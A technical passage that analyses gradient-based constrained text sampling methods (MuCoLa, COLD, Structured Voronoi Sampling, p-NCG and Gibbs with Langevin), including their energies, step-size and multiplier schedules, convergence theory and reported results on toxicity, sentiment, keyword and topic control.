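The drawback is that every model in the energy has to use the same embeddings. Mix-and-Match can use a ready-made classifier, but MuCoLa usually cannot. For its sentiment and toxicity constraints, MuCoLa replaces RoBERTa's embedding table with GPT-2 Large's, adds a layer that converts the vectors to RoBERTa's smaller size, and fine-tunes the result on labelled text. A language model with different embeddings would need a new classifier.

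### Low energy between the words

In preliminary experiments without projection, Kumar and colleagues found that most low-energy solutions were garbled text. They give no figures and attribute the problem to the general sensitivity of neural networks to unusual inputs.

MuCoLa computes the probability of the next embedding ẽ as

P(ẽ) = exp(h · ẽ) / (sum over all real tokens v of exp(h · eᵥ))

where h is a vector that the language model computes from the preceding text and eᵥ is the embedding of token v. If ẽ is a real token's embedding, this is its ordinary probability. If ẽ lies elsewhere, it appears in the numerator but not in the denominator, and the "probability" can exceed 1. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, both with h · e = 5, so each has a probability of 0.5. A vector twice as long as one of these embeddings gets exp(10) / (2 × exp(5)), or about 74. Making the vector even longer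 lowers the energy further. Without projection, the fluency term can therefore reward points that correspond to no word.

The classifier has a similar weakness because it was trained only on real tokens, which left its output on other vectors unconstrained. Small changes to many coordinates can also add up. Suppose that moving any coordinate by one unit in the favourable direction adds 0.1 to the classifier's positive logit. Shifting all 25,600 coordinates of a 20-token text by only 0.01 would then add 25.6, enough to turn a probability of 0.02 into near certainty. Each token's vector would have moved a distance of only about 0.36, and the nearest words might still form the original complaint.

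Projection prevents both problems by evaluating the energy only at real tokens. The sampler can still exploit a classifier using real words, such as a string of praise. MuCoCO always fed real tokens to its models, yet in early tests it quickly satisfied the constraints with disfluent sentences.

### Why small updates have no effect

MuCoLa's update for each position is

e′ = Proj(e − η∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) ξ)

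where Proj returns the nearest embedding of a real token and β controls the noise. This projection takes place after every step, which makes the step size η far more important than in ordinary Langevin dynamics.

Let u be the update before projection, and let r be the distance from e to another token's embedding. The updated vector is closer to that embedding than to e only if u moves it more than r/2 in that embedding's direction. An update shorter than half the distance from e to the nearest other embedding therefore cannot change the word.

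For example, suppose the nearest other token is at distance 2 and the energy falls in its direction with a slope of 4. Without noise, a step size of 0.2 moves the vector by 0.8, and the projection returns it to where it started, so even a thousand such steps leave the token unchanged. A step size of 0.3 moves the vector by 1.2, which is enough to change the token. A step size of 10 moves it by 40, where the nearest embedding may belong to an unrelated word. Ordinary Langevin dynamics can compensate for a smaller step size with more steps, but the projection discards any movement too small to change the token.

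Noise can push a vector over the boundary, but this becomes unlikely later in the run. At a step size of 0.3, the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction falls from 1.73 when β is 5 to 0.17 when β is 0.05. A push of more than 1 towards a particular token is therefore common at the start, but at the end it requires noise of almost six standard deviations.

Kumar and colleagues deal with this by changing the step size η during the run. When the text stops changing and satisfies every constraint, the program raises η linearly to a maximum over 40 steps. If the text still does not change, the program returns it. Otherwise the run continues for up to 250 steps, and the program then selects the most probable text that appeared at least five times. If there is none, it starts again. If the restarts also fail, it returns a GPT-2 continuation drawn by nucleus sampling, whether or not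 this meets the constraints.

The paper does not give values for the initial or maximum step size. Its formal algorithm also uses a different selection rule, returning the most probable text among the steps where all constraints held. Under either rule, the program searches for stable or probable text instead of simply returning the chain's last state.

### Thresholds instead of weights

Fixed weights are laborious to tune and, as Kumar, Malmi and colleagues point out, can miss some good compromises. Suppose three texts have fluency energies of 10, 14 and 16 and formality energies of 5, 3 and 0.5. The middle text has a lower weighted sum than the most fluent one only if the formality weight is above 2, and a lower sum than the most formal one only if the weight is below 0.8. No weight meets both conditions, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects the middle text, even though it is the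 most fluent text with a formality energy of 3 or less.

A threshold expresses that requirement directly. For one constraint f and threshold ε, the task is to find text with a low −log P(y) subject to f(y) ≤ ε. The Lagrangian combines the two parts in one energy:

E(y, λ) = −log P(y) + λ(f(y) − ε)

The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as the constraint's weight. The sampler moves the text down the gradient of E, while a separate update moves λ up it. The derivative of E with respect to λ is f(y) − ε, so the update is

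λ ← max(0, λ + α(f(y) − ε))

Each constraint's weight grows in proportion to the violation and shrinks once the text satisfies the constraint. MuCoLa starts every weight at 0 and updates it every 20 steps with a rate α of 1.0. If the text stops changing while it still violates a constraint, MuCoLa updates that constraint's weight at every step until the text changes again.

For example, the three continuations of "The movie" had fluency energies of 12, 15 and 30, and sentiment energies of 4, 0.5 and 0.01. Suppose the classifier's probability of "positive" must be at least 0.5, so that ε = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the sampler always finds the lowest-energy text before the next update.

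| Step | Current text | f − ε | New multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Dull | +3.31 | 3.31 |
| 40 | Warm | −0.19 | 3.11 |
| 60 | Warm | −0.19 | 2.92 |
| 240 | Warm | −0.19 | 1.18 |

One update brings the weight into the useful range, 0.86 to 30.6 for these texts, without the user having to know that range in advance. The warm sentence then satisfies the constraint, so the weight never gets near the level at which the praise words would be preferred.

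The threshold must still be one that ordinary prose can satisfy, or it can ruin the text. If the user demands a probability of 0.9, the warm sentence falls short at 0.61, and λ keeps rising by about 0.39 per update. After 68 more updates, λ passes 30.6 and the praise words become the lowest-energy text. Because the warm sentence is stable, the program updates λ at every step and could reach the praise words within 250 steps. At one update every 20 steps, this would take much longer than the whole run.

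Multipliers can also oscillate. In the table, λ would fall below 0.86 at step 280 if the run continued. The complaint would then return and push λ up again. Both systems therefore use damping, which adds the current violation, multiplied by a constant d, to the weight:

effective weight = λ + d(f(y) − ε)

Adding a penalty of d(f(y) − ε)² / 2 to the energy gives this gradient. In the formality example, a penalty with d = 1 gives the middle text the lowest energy for any λ between 1 and about 2.05. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues describe damping only as a way to converge faster, but here it also makes the desired compromise reachable. Without it, changing λ would only switch between the two extremes.

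MuCoCO's results show that several thresholds can work together. When it rewrote informal sentences with only a formality constraint, a classifier judged 93 per cent of the outputs formal, compared with 78 per cent without constraints, but similarity to the source fell. Adding two content constraints restored the similarity and kept 92 per cent formal. In French-to-English translation, the formality constraint raised the share of formal translations from 0 to 30 per cent but lowered BLEU from 42.1 to 37.5. Adding a content constraint raised BLEU only to 39.8 and reduced the formal share to 23 per cent.

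MuCoCO also starts with loose thresholds and tightens them between steps 40 and 80, so that the text becomes fluent before the constraints take effect. MuCoLa instead relies on infrequent multiplier updates during the noisy early steps.

### Does the energy return to the plain language model?

Kumar and colleagues argue that MuCoLa preserves the language model's distribution. They say that once the constraints hold, the multipliers fall to zero and the energy becomes −log P(y), so the output is a sample from the model.

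This is plausible only when the model would probably have satisfied the constraints anyway. In the table above, λ is still 1.18 at the last update. If it did reach zero, the plain model would again favor the complaint by about 20 to 1. A constraint changes which text is favored only while its weight is positive. *Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo* (2024) deals with constraints on averages over a distribution. Solving that problem means finding the right multipliers and sampling from the distribution they define, which generally differs from the original one.

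When every text must meet a threshold, the natural target is the language model's distribution restricted to the texts that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged. MuCoLa's noise schedule changes those relative probabilities. The noise has variance 2ηβ, where η is the step size, so the effective temperature is β at any step size. MuCoLa lowers β from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 steps, passing below 1 after about 35, then holds it there for the remaining 150. By the end, even with all multipliers at zero, an ideal Langevin chain would sample from a distribution proportional to P(y)²⁰ rather than from P(y). *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that, even without cooling, projection also prevents the chain from sampling from its stated distribution.

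The longer outputs fit this explanation. The figures below are for positive text, with one classifier trained on SST-2, a set of labelled film reviews.

| Length in tokens | Perplexity: GPT-2 | Perplexity: MuCoLa | Distinct triples: GPT-2 | Distinct triples: MuCoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54.9 | 28.8 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 38.6 | 27.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 36.3 | 15.3 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Many of MuCoLa's 50-token texts end in repetition. One continuation of "Once upon a time" says twice that the narrator "was a big fan of the" film *The Big Lebowski*. Kumar and colleagues point out that language models give repeated sequences unusually high probabilities and that MuCoLa is designed to find probable text. But ordinary sampling from the same GPT-2 model gives much more varied text, so the repetition is evidence that MuCoLa's outputs are not samples from that model.

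A rough calculation shows why temperature matters. A 50-token text with a perplexity of 15.3 has an energy about 43 lower than one with a perplexity of 36.3. Each lower-perplexity text is therefore far more probable, but ordinary sampling mostly produces higher-perplexity texts because there are vastly more of them. Dividing by T = 0.05 raises the difference to about 860, which is too large for the number of higher-perplexity texts to offset. Longer texts increase the difference and leave more room for a phrase to repeat.

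MuCoLa's chains probably end far from convergence to this sharpened distribution. A perfect sampler at T = 0.05 would return texts close to the most probable ones, with much lower perplexities than those in the table. Short runs and the projection leave the chains in different local minima, which helps keep the outputs varied.

### Toxicity and the threshold sweep

In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The constraint required a toxicity probability below 0.01 on the internal classifier. Perspective API, an external classifier, then scored the outputs. The toxicity column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

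| System | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity | Acceptable on CoLA | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 | 88.3% | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 37.1% | 12.97 | 88.5% | 0.82 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 85.5% | 0.83 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.20 | 89.8% | 0.83 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 8.8% | 29.92 | 88.2% | 0.83 |

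DAPT fine-tunes the language model on non-toxic text. GeDi and DExperts change each next-token probability using additional language models trained on wanted and unwanted text. MuCoLa and DExperts had the least toxic outputs, and human raters found the two about equally toxic and equally fluent.

Kumar and colleagues rank systems by how close their perplexity is to that of unconstrained GPT-2, not by how low it is. This baseline is 25.45 in the table of toxicity results but 38.6 in the table's caption. MuCoLa is the closest system if the baseline is 25.45, but DExperts would be closest if it were 38.6. The table is almost certainly right, because *DExperts* (2021) reports 25.45 for GPT-2 on this task, and its figures for DAPT and GeDi also match the table's. The 38.6 comes from the sentiment experiment. The comparison somewhat favors MuCoLa, though, because it uses the smallest version of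 DExperts. The medium and large versions had perplexities of about 32.5 and were only slightly more toxic.

A smaller test with 100 prompts varied the threshold:

| Highest allowed toxicity probability | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity | Acceptable on CoLA | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.8% | 32.1 | 87.5% | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 20.0% | 33.0 | 87.5% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 15.8% | 31.2 | 86.3% | 0.83 |
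| 0.01 | 9.4% | 28.8 | 87.1% | 0.83 |

Tightening the threshold clearly reduced toxicity and did not raise perplexity. The researchers conclude that MuCoLa, unlike the other systems, can control text without making it less fluent. That conclusion is too general, because avoiding toxicity is an easy constraint. If all prompts carried the same risk, GPT-2's 52 per cent would mean that only about 3 per cent of its continuations were toxic. Most fluent text is already harmless, so avoiding toxicity rarely requires an unusual sentence.

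In the same test, chains that all began from the same greedy GPT-2 continuation ended up as diverse as those that began from random tokens, with a distinct-triple score of 0.83 in both cases. Most of MuCoLa's variety therefore comes from the noise, which is large enough early on to erase the influence of the starting text.

### Positive sentiment

Making text positive is harder, since GPT-2 writes positive continuations only about half the time. The experiment used 15 prompts and 20 outputs per prompt at each length. These are the results at 20 tokens, with sentiment judged by an external classifier trained on 15 datasets:

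| System and training data | Positive | Perplexity | Acceptable on CoLA | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.3% | 38.6 | 78.7% | 0.88 |
| FUDGE, SST-2 | 79.3% | 10.3 | 94.0% | 0.84 |
| GeDi, SST-2 | 99.7% | 268.7 | 54.0% | 0.84 |
| DExperts, SST-2 | 95.4% | 55.4 | 81.6% | 0.87 |
| MuCoLa, one classifier, SST-2 | 88.0% | 27.9 | 80.8% | 0.82 |
| MuCoLa, one classifier, Yelp | 83.0% | 32.2 | 76.0% | 0.80 |
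| MuCoLa, both classifiers | 96.0% | 28.9 | 76.7% | 0.74 |

GeDi satisfied the constraint almost every time, but only 54 per cent of its outputs were grammatically acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues put a GeDi-style classifier into MuCoLa's energy, 93.3 per cent of outputs were positive and 77.7 per cent were grammatically acceptable, with a perplexity of 45.6. The more likely cause of GeDi's ungrammatical outputs is therefore the way it applies the classifier to each next token, not the type of classifier.

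Using two internal classifiers with different training data worked better than using either one alone. All three external classifiers in the study labeled a larger share of the texts positive, presumably because two classifiers are less likely to be wrong about the same text. But the external classifiers were not fully independent, since one was also trained on SST-2 and another on Yelp.

The second classifier also reduced diversity, with distinct triples falling to 0.74, compared with 0.82 for SST-2 alone and 0.88 for GPT-2. One output continues "Once upon a time" with a world that "was a very beautiful, and a very good, place". Such text is positive and mostly grammatical but has little content, which no term in the energy rewards. In a human evaluation, MuCoLa did slightly better than DExperts on sentiment and topic, and slightly worse on fluency. The evaluation covered only 30 pairs of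 texts, so the differences amount to a few votes.

The fallback to ordinary sampling also affects these figures, because normal GPT-2 text moves the average perplexity closer to the GPT-2 baseline and so improves MuCoLa's score on the paper's measure of fluency. The paper does not report how often MuCoLa failed and used the fallback, but the sentiment scores give an upper limit. If fallback texts were positive 61.3 per cent of the time, they could make up at most about 10 per cent of the outputs with two classifiers and 31 per cent with the SST-2 classifier alone. At 31 per cent, the sampler's own texts would have an average perplexity of about 23 instead of 27.9, further from the baseline of 38.6.

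The experiment omits a useful comparison with rejection sampling, which would draw ordinary continuations from GPT-2 and keep the first one that passes the internal classifier. MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as left-to-right decoding, so GPT-2 could generate at least 15 continuations in the same time, and one of them would almost certainly be positive. Rejection sampling would give exact samples from the language model subject to the threshold, without any weights, gradients or repetition caused by cooling. It would not work for rare properties, such as the presence of four unrelated words.

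### Keywords

A keyword constraint has a natural threshold. For each position n, MuCoLa turns the squared distances between the current embedding and all real embeddings into probabilities:

πₙ(v) = exp(−‖ẽₙ − eᵥ‖²) / (sum over all tokens u of exp(−‖ẽₙ − eᵤ‖²))

The constraint term is −log πₙ(w) for the required word w at position n. As in COLD's similarity term, the position is chosen partly at random, favouring places where w is already probable. If w is at that position, the distance to its embedding is zero and the term equals its value for w's own embedding. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold to this value plus 0.1. In the embedding tables they checked, every other token gave w a lower probability, so comparing the term with the threshold indicates whether w is there.

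On CommonGen, the researchers used GPT-2 XL without a prompt and compared MuCoLa with published results:

| System | Keyword coverage | Perplexity | Human fluency rating (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMH | 71.3% | 1,545 | 1.72 |
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 28.61 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 54.98 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 99.7% | 23.50 | 2.29 |

MuCoLa has the best coverage and the lowest perplexity, but human raters found NeuroLogic more fluent. One reason for the disagreement is that MuCoLa selected its outputs by GPT-2 XL perplexity, which the evaluation also used. For each keyword set, the program generated texts of 10, 20 and 40 tokens, with up to three restarts each, and used GPT-2 XL to extend the shorter ones to 40 tokens. It then chose the output with the lowest perplexity from those that contained the keywords.

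The unconstrained continuation can also hide ungrammatical text near the start. One output begins "The bean pour bowl roast is a machine", with all five keywords in its first eight words, before continuing in more normal English. If the perplexity covers the whole output, about 30 ordinary tokens can outweigh the ungrammatical opening. MuCoLa had much higher perplexities in later tests on another keyword task, 125 in *BOLT* (2023) and 475 in Pynadath and Zhang's experiments.

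Requiring specific words harmed the output much less in translation. On 414 English sentences with prescribed German terms, MuCoLa included every term and scored 33.1 on BLEU, compared with 32.9 for the unconstrained translation. The constraint required few changes because the unconstrained system had already used 85.3 per cent of the terms and the source sentence determines most of the remaining text.

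In a preliminary test on news summaries, MuCoLa made a false claim that neither coverage nor perplexity would detect. The source article reported that Ivory Coast had won a football tournament from which Morocco had withdrawn. When the summary had to mention the sports court CAS, MuCoLa wrote that "Morocco won the tournament". Both metrics would miss the error because the sentence is fluent and the summary includes the required name. The summarisation model's probability was the only part of the energy that connected the summary to the article.

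### Conflicting constraints

Kumar and colleagues also tried to generate positive text containing a word typical of negative text, and the reverse. They combined the two sentiment classifiers with one keyword, and MuCoLa failed almost 90 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the constraints being incompatible in most situations.

However, the constraints are rarely incompatible in English. One successful output recommends a book "to any monster or horror fan", which is natural and clearly positive. The difficulty is more likely in finding such a sentence by changing tokens according to local gradients. Adding "disaster" to a cheerful sentence worsens the classifier's score, and removing it violates the keyword constraint. Several other words may have to change together before both constraints hold.

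The multipliers can make this harder. A constraint's weight keeps growing while the text violates it, but the weight of the fluency term stays at 1, so fluency has less and less influence if the sampler cannot find a text that satisfies both constraints. Even some of the selected successes read awkwardly, such as a continuation about a brewery with "brutal, amazing, and best-tasting best-beer". If the search fails, MuCoLa falls back to an ordinary GPT-2 continuation that may satisfy neither constraint, whereas a sampler with fixed weights would settle on some compromise between the two.

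## Whether these chains sample the stated distribution

The energy in COLD or MuCoLa defines a distribution over texts, but the chains do not sample from it, even if they run indefinitely at a constant temperature of 1. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) made this criticism and proposed a sampler that gives each token its own region of space. *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) analysed the errors further and introduced samplers that do converge to the right distribution. Both studies used versions of GPT-2 and generated about 20 tokens per text.

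### Where the chains go wrong

COLD's target is a distribution over real texts, but its chain moves through a continuous space in which most points correspond to no text. How often a token appears therefore depends partly on how much of the space rounds to it. Du and colleagues illustrate this with "water" and "beer", two words of equal energy. If slang synonyms such as "booze" lie close to "beer", many points near "beer" round to one of them instead. If five words shared a region as large as that of "water", each would appear about a fifth as often as "water", even though the energy makes them all equally probable.

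This analysis simplifies COLD by treating it as a chain on embeddings. COLD works on vocabulary scores, where each token has its own coordinate, so the crowding example fits it only loosely. The general objection still holds, because the energy of a blend is a poor guide to how probable the finished text should be.

MuCoLa returns to real tokens after every step, but its update uses only the gradient of the energy there, not its value. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with one-dimensional embeddings −1 and 1, and the energy is 0 everywhere, so both tokens should be equally common. Now add x³ − 3x to the energy. Its slope, 3x² − 3, is zero at both tokens, so every MuCoLa update stays the same. But the energy is now 2 at −1 and −2 at 1, so the token at 1 should be about 55 times as common, while MuCoLa would still return each token half the time.

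A Metropolis–Hastings test would use the missing energy values, but neither system applies one. Very small steps normally make the test unnecessary, but not with MuCoLa's projection. If "water" and "beer" have equal energy, a correct chain must move from "water" to "beer" as often as it moves back. With projection, a noisy step from "water" is less likely to land nearest to "beer" than a step from "beer" is to land nearest to "water", because many steps toward "beer" land nearer to one of its synonyms.

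### Why MuCoLa cannot simply add the test

The acceptance rule needs the probability of proposing the new text from the old one, and of proposing the old text from the new one. MuCoLa proposes token v whenever the noisy vector lands in C(v), the region closer to v's embedding than to any other. The probability of that is

q(v | x) = ∫ over C(v) of N(z; x − η∇E(x), 2η) dz

where N is the normal density with the given mean and variance. Drawing from this distribution is easy. Computing the probability of a particular draw means integrating over a region with up to 50,256 flat faces in 768 dimensions, even for the smallest GPT-2, and the program would have to do this at every position that changed.

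Computing the volume of such a region exactly is #P-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. Du and colleagues also tried approximate algorithms, which barely worked beyond 100 dimensions. This obstacle is specific to the projection. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), for example, avoids it by using a language model to propose a new ending for the text, because the probability of that proposal is easy to calculate.

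### Structured Voronoi Sampling

Amini and colleagues keep the continuous position but redesign the energy. They divide the embedding space into Voronoi cells, one for each token, and spread each token's probability over its cell. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and cells of area 3 and 1, an even spread gives densities of 0.2 and 0.4. A point drawn from this distribution falls in the first cell 60 per cent of the time and in the second 40 per cent. The method itself uses a truncated normal density in each cell, positioned according to the language model's gradient at that token, but the total probability in each cell still equals the token's probability.

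The energy now jumps at every border between cells, which ordinary Langevin dynamics does not handle. Structured Voronoi Sampling (SVS) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the point a random momentum r and lets it travel like a particle for several small steps. The total energy is

H = E(x) + ‖r‖² / 2

The gradient changes the momentum at each step, and a Metropolis–Hastings test on H corrects for numerical error. Langevin dynamics is the special case that takes only one step with each randomly drawn momentum.

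At a border, the particle behaves like a ball reaching a ledge. Let r⊥ be the part of its momentum that points at the border and ΔE the jump in energy on the other side. If r⊥² exceeds 2ΔE, the particle crosses, and r⊥ changes in size to √(r⊥² − 2ΔE). Otherwise it bounces back. With r⊥ = 3, a rise of 2.5 slows the particle to 2, a rise of 5 turns it back, and a drop of 8 speeds it up to 5. H stays the same in every case, so the jumps do not cause rejections. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared length of r⊥ where it should divide by the length.)

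Amini and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the right distribution, but the proof assumes that the size of each cell is known. Computing that size requires the same intractable integral that blocks the correction of MuCoLa, so for text they treat all cells as equal in size. In the two-token example, this would raise the first token's share from 60 to 82 per cent, and such errors multiply over a 20-token text. Their text experiments also leave out the acceptance test, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The version of SVS that generates text is therefore not exact either.

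### p-NCG: a proposal over tokens

Du and colleagues avoid the integral by never leaving the set of real tokens. Their sampler, p-NCG (p-norm constrained gradient), gives every candidate text x′ the proposal probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp( −½ ∇E(x) · (x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ / (2α) )

where α is the step size, equal to 2η in the notation of the earlier Langevin updates. The gradient term estimates how much the energy would change and favours texts for which it would fall. The distance term keeps the proposal close to the current text, where that estimate is more reliable.

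Both terms are sums over positions, so the program can draw the new token at each position separately from a softmax over the vocabulary. One gradient computation gives all these probabilities and a second, at x′, gives the reverse probabilities, which makes the acceptance test straightforward. The number of synonyms around "beer" no longer matters, because the proposal depends on the distance to "beer" itself and not on the size of its cell.

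The factor of ½ makes the forward and backward moves nearly balance even before any acceptance test. If the energy is close to linear between x and x′, the forward proposal contains the factor exp(−ΔE/2) and the reverse proposal contains exp(+ΔE/2). Their ratio is exp(−ΔE), which is how much more probable x′ should be than x. The derivation in the paper's appendix omits the ½, but the main text correctly includes it.

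With p = 2, the distance is the ordinary squared distance, and the sampler is an existing method for discrete distributions. On GPT-2, this version rejected too many proposals because a few coordinates with large differences dominated the distance. For example, in a hypothetical embedding space with 768 coordinates, one token might differ from the current one by 0.1 in every coordinate, and another by 5 in one coordinate and 0.05 in the rest. Their squared distances are 7.7 and 26.9, so the second token looks much farther away. With p = 1, the distance is the sum of absolute differences, which is 76.8 for the first token and 43.4 for the second, so the second is closer. Du and colleagues tried values of p from 1 to 2, found that lower ones worked better, and used p = 1.

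Two theorems cover p-NCG without the acceptance test, on distributions whose log-probability is a quadratic function of the embeddings. One shows that the chain's long-run distribution approaches the target as α goes to zero. The other shows that the number of steps needed to get near that long-run distribution grows at least in proportion to exp(c/(2α)), where c is the smallest distance between any two different texts. If c/(2α) is 10, the exponential is about 22,000, and halving α raises it to almost 500 million. Without the test, the chain therefore approaches the target only as its convergence becomes extremely slow, which is a strong argument for keeping the test.

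GPT-2's energy is not quadratic, so neither theorem covers it. The acceptance test and p-NCG's ability to propose any text from any other guarantee convergence instead. According to *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024), some earlier proposal distributions for text may lack this ability, which can break convergence. The guarantee does not limit how long convergence takes.

### Changing one token at a time

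The companion sampler, Gibbs with Langevin (GwL), picks one position and proposes a new token for it. Exact Gibbs sampling would have to score the text with each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens in that position. GwL estimates all these energies from a single gradient, and the acceptance test corrects for the estimate:

q(x′ₙ) ∝ exp( −∇ₙE(x) · (x′ₙ − xₙ) − ‖x′ₙ − xₙ‖ₚᵖ / α ), and 0 for the current token

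Without the distance term, the chain would reject almost every proposal, because the gradient at one token predicts the energy at faraway tokens very poorly. Excluding the current token ensures that every proposal changes the token.

p-NCG makes large changes to a random starting text, since it often replaces several tokens at once and still gets a reasonable share of its proposals accepted. Once sentences take shape, it proposes at most one change at a time and about 15 per cent of its proposals leave the text as it was. Du and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that starts with p-NCG and switches to GwL as the chain begins to settle.

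### Tests against a known distribution

Amini and colleagues tested the samplers on a vocabulary of four tokens at the corners of a square, where all the Voronoi cells are the same size and Voronoi sampling is therefore exact. They drew 200 samples with each method at six temperatures, after discarding the first 500 steps. Voronoi sampling came closest to the true probabilities, and its lead was clearest at low temperatures, where the energy jumps are large. Their version of MuCoLa included an acceptance test that used energy differences but left out the intractable proposal probabilities. After 100 steps at a temperature of 0.25, it still returned the most probable token too rarely. Because the cells were all the same size, the experiment could not show the error that unequal cells cause in real vocabularies.

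Du and colleagues tested the samplers on a small model with five positions in a ring and two possible tokens, −1 and +1. The energy is lower when neighbouring tokens match. With their settings, each of the two uniform texts should appear 16.5 per cent of the time, each of the 20 texts with two mismatched pairs about 3.1 per cent, and each of the 10 texts with four mismatched pairs about 0.6 per cent. The COLD-like chain's long-run distribution was far from these values. MuCoLa came fairly close for some step sizes but was not exact for any. p-NCG, GwL and a plain Metropolis sampler without gradients converged at similar speeds. The test therefore confirms that the new samplers are correct, but it does not show that gradients help.

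SVS converged fastest on the ring, which again has cells of equal size. MuCoLa levelled off some distance from the target. Du and colleagues tuned its step size to minimise average energy, not the distance to the target, so another step size might have left a smaller gap.

They then sampled 20-token texts from GPT-2 without constraints, starting from random tokens. Within 100 steps, the average energy of the p-NCG and GwL chains fell to that of ordinary GPT-2 samples, while MuCoLa's stayed higher. They say that exact sampling gives the lowest possible average energy, but this is wrong because always returning the most probable text would give a lower one. Matching the average is good evidence of correct sampling, but not proof.

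### A wrong sampler or a wrong energy

Bad text can come from an energy that makes it probable or from a sampler that returns it too often. In the invented "The movie" example, an accurate sampler would return the praise words nearly every time at a sentiment weight of 50, and only a lower weight or a better classifier would help. At a weight of 10, the praise words should appear about four times in 100,000 draws. If they appeared often, the error would be in the sampler, and adjusting the weight might only hide it.

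Correcting the sampler can make the output worse. A chain that gets stuck in an ordinary sentence may hide the fact that an energy term is weighted far too heavily. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a sampler's bias might compensate for an imperfect energy, as COLD's top-k filter does on purpose.

For easy constraints, a rough calculation can help show whether a loss of fluency comes from the target distribution or the sampler. A classifier term can only reweight texts that the language model already produces. If about half of those texts clearly satisfy the constraint, the exact constrained distribution can make any kind of text, including disfluent text, at most about twice as common as it is in the model's own output. A large loss of fluency must then come from the sampler.

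### Restaurant reviews and sentiment

Both studies tested control of topic and sentiment. The topic test used the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on short restaurant descriptions, to generate 20 texts targeting each of seven types of food. The internal classifier used GPT-2's embeddings, and a separately trained RoBERTa was used to evaluate the results. In this table, "Voronoi Langevin" means Langevin dynamics on the Voronoi energy, without the special treatment of borders.

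| System | Right topic | Perplexity | Distinct triples | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 12% | 5.1 | 0.67 | 55% | 21.3 | 0.71 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 0.65 | 57% | 24.3 | 0.70 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 0.51 | 66% | 85.7 | 0.53 |
| Voronoi Langevin | 91% | 14.3 | 0.51 | 82% | 26.8 | 0.41 |
| SVS | 92% | 13.9 | 0.49 | 84% | 32.7 | 0.41 |
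| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 | 0.78 | 92% | 39.0 | 0.98 |
| p-NCG + GwL | 99% | 5.2 | 0.68 | 96% | 23.6 | 0.97 |

SVS satisfied the constraints much more often than MuCoLa, but its handling of borders contributed little. Voronoi Langevin did almost as well on topic and took 31 seconds per batch, against 84 for SVS. The improvement over MuCoLa more likely comes from keeping the continuous position between steps, which both Voronoi methods do. Small moves that MuCoLa's projection would discard can then add up to a change of token.

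MuCoLa's average perplexity on the topic task is misleading because two of the seven food types raise it sharply. Amini and colleagues report perplexities of 88 for French food and 83 for Japanese food, but the other five types average 12. On fast food, MuCoLa had a success rate of 95 per cent and a perplexity of 5.4, lower than SVS's 11.4.

The sentiment results for MuCoLa point to a faulty sampler. GPT-2 already produced the requested sentiment 55 per cent of the time, so the constraint alone could hardly have quadrupled the perplexity. But both studies describe MuCoLa as a chain with a fixed classifier weight, without the original system's adaptive weights, cooling and final selection. Kumar and colleagues reported a perplexity of about 28 for the full system on 20-token texts. The full system's extra features may have offset part of the sampler's error while making the text more predictable.

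The hybrid comes closest to what exact sampling should produce. Ordinary reviews of Indian restaurants should be about as fluent as restaurant reviews in general, and the hybrid's perplexity is 5.2, close to the 5.1 of uncontrolled GPT-2. One of its samples reads "The Golden Curry is a Chinese food restaurant with a 5 out 5 rating", which is missing only an "of". MuCoLa's sample for the same topic includes "It has food and high customer rating" and never mentions Chinese food.

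p-NCG has the same target distribution as the hybrid but a noticeably higher perplexity on both tasks. Two converged chains would agree, so at least one had not converged after 4,000 steps on topic and 10,000 on sentiment. p-NCG is the likelier one, since its sentiment perplexity is almost twice that of GPT-2. A sampler that is correct in the long run can still return unconverged text when the program stops it.

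About one in eight uncontrolled GPT-2 reviews had the right topic, so rejection sampling could have supplied exact samples for comparison. It could also have done so in MuCoLa's original sentiment test, but neither study includes this comparison.

### Were the weights the same?

The table does not cleanly isolate the effect of the sampler. Du and colleagues took the figures for the first five systems from the earlier study, which used classifier weights of 2 for MuCoLa and 1.5 for the Voronoi methods. Their December 2023 preprint lists the same weights, with 1.25 for p-NCG. The published version lists 25 for every sampler, although its topic results are identical to the preprint's.

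If 1.25 is right, p-NCG achieved better control with a lower weight, which is strong evidence for the sampler. If p-NCG used 25, the new samplers weighted the constraint more than ten times as heavily as the older ones did, and part of their success may come from the energy. Their good perplexity would then suggest that the classifier confidently recognises ordinary reviews, since a heavy weight does little damage in that case.

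The sentiment comparison has further problems. The earlier study generated only positive text, whereas the new samplers generated both positive and negative text. The internal and external classifiers were both trained on SST-2 film reviews, so they may make the same mistakes. The two studies also define diversity differently, which could explain why the hybrid's diversity score is far above GPT-2's.

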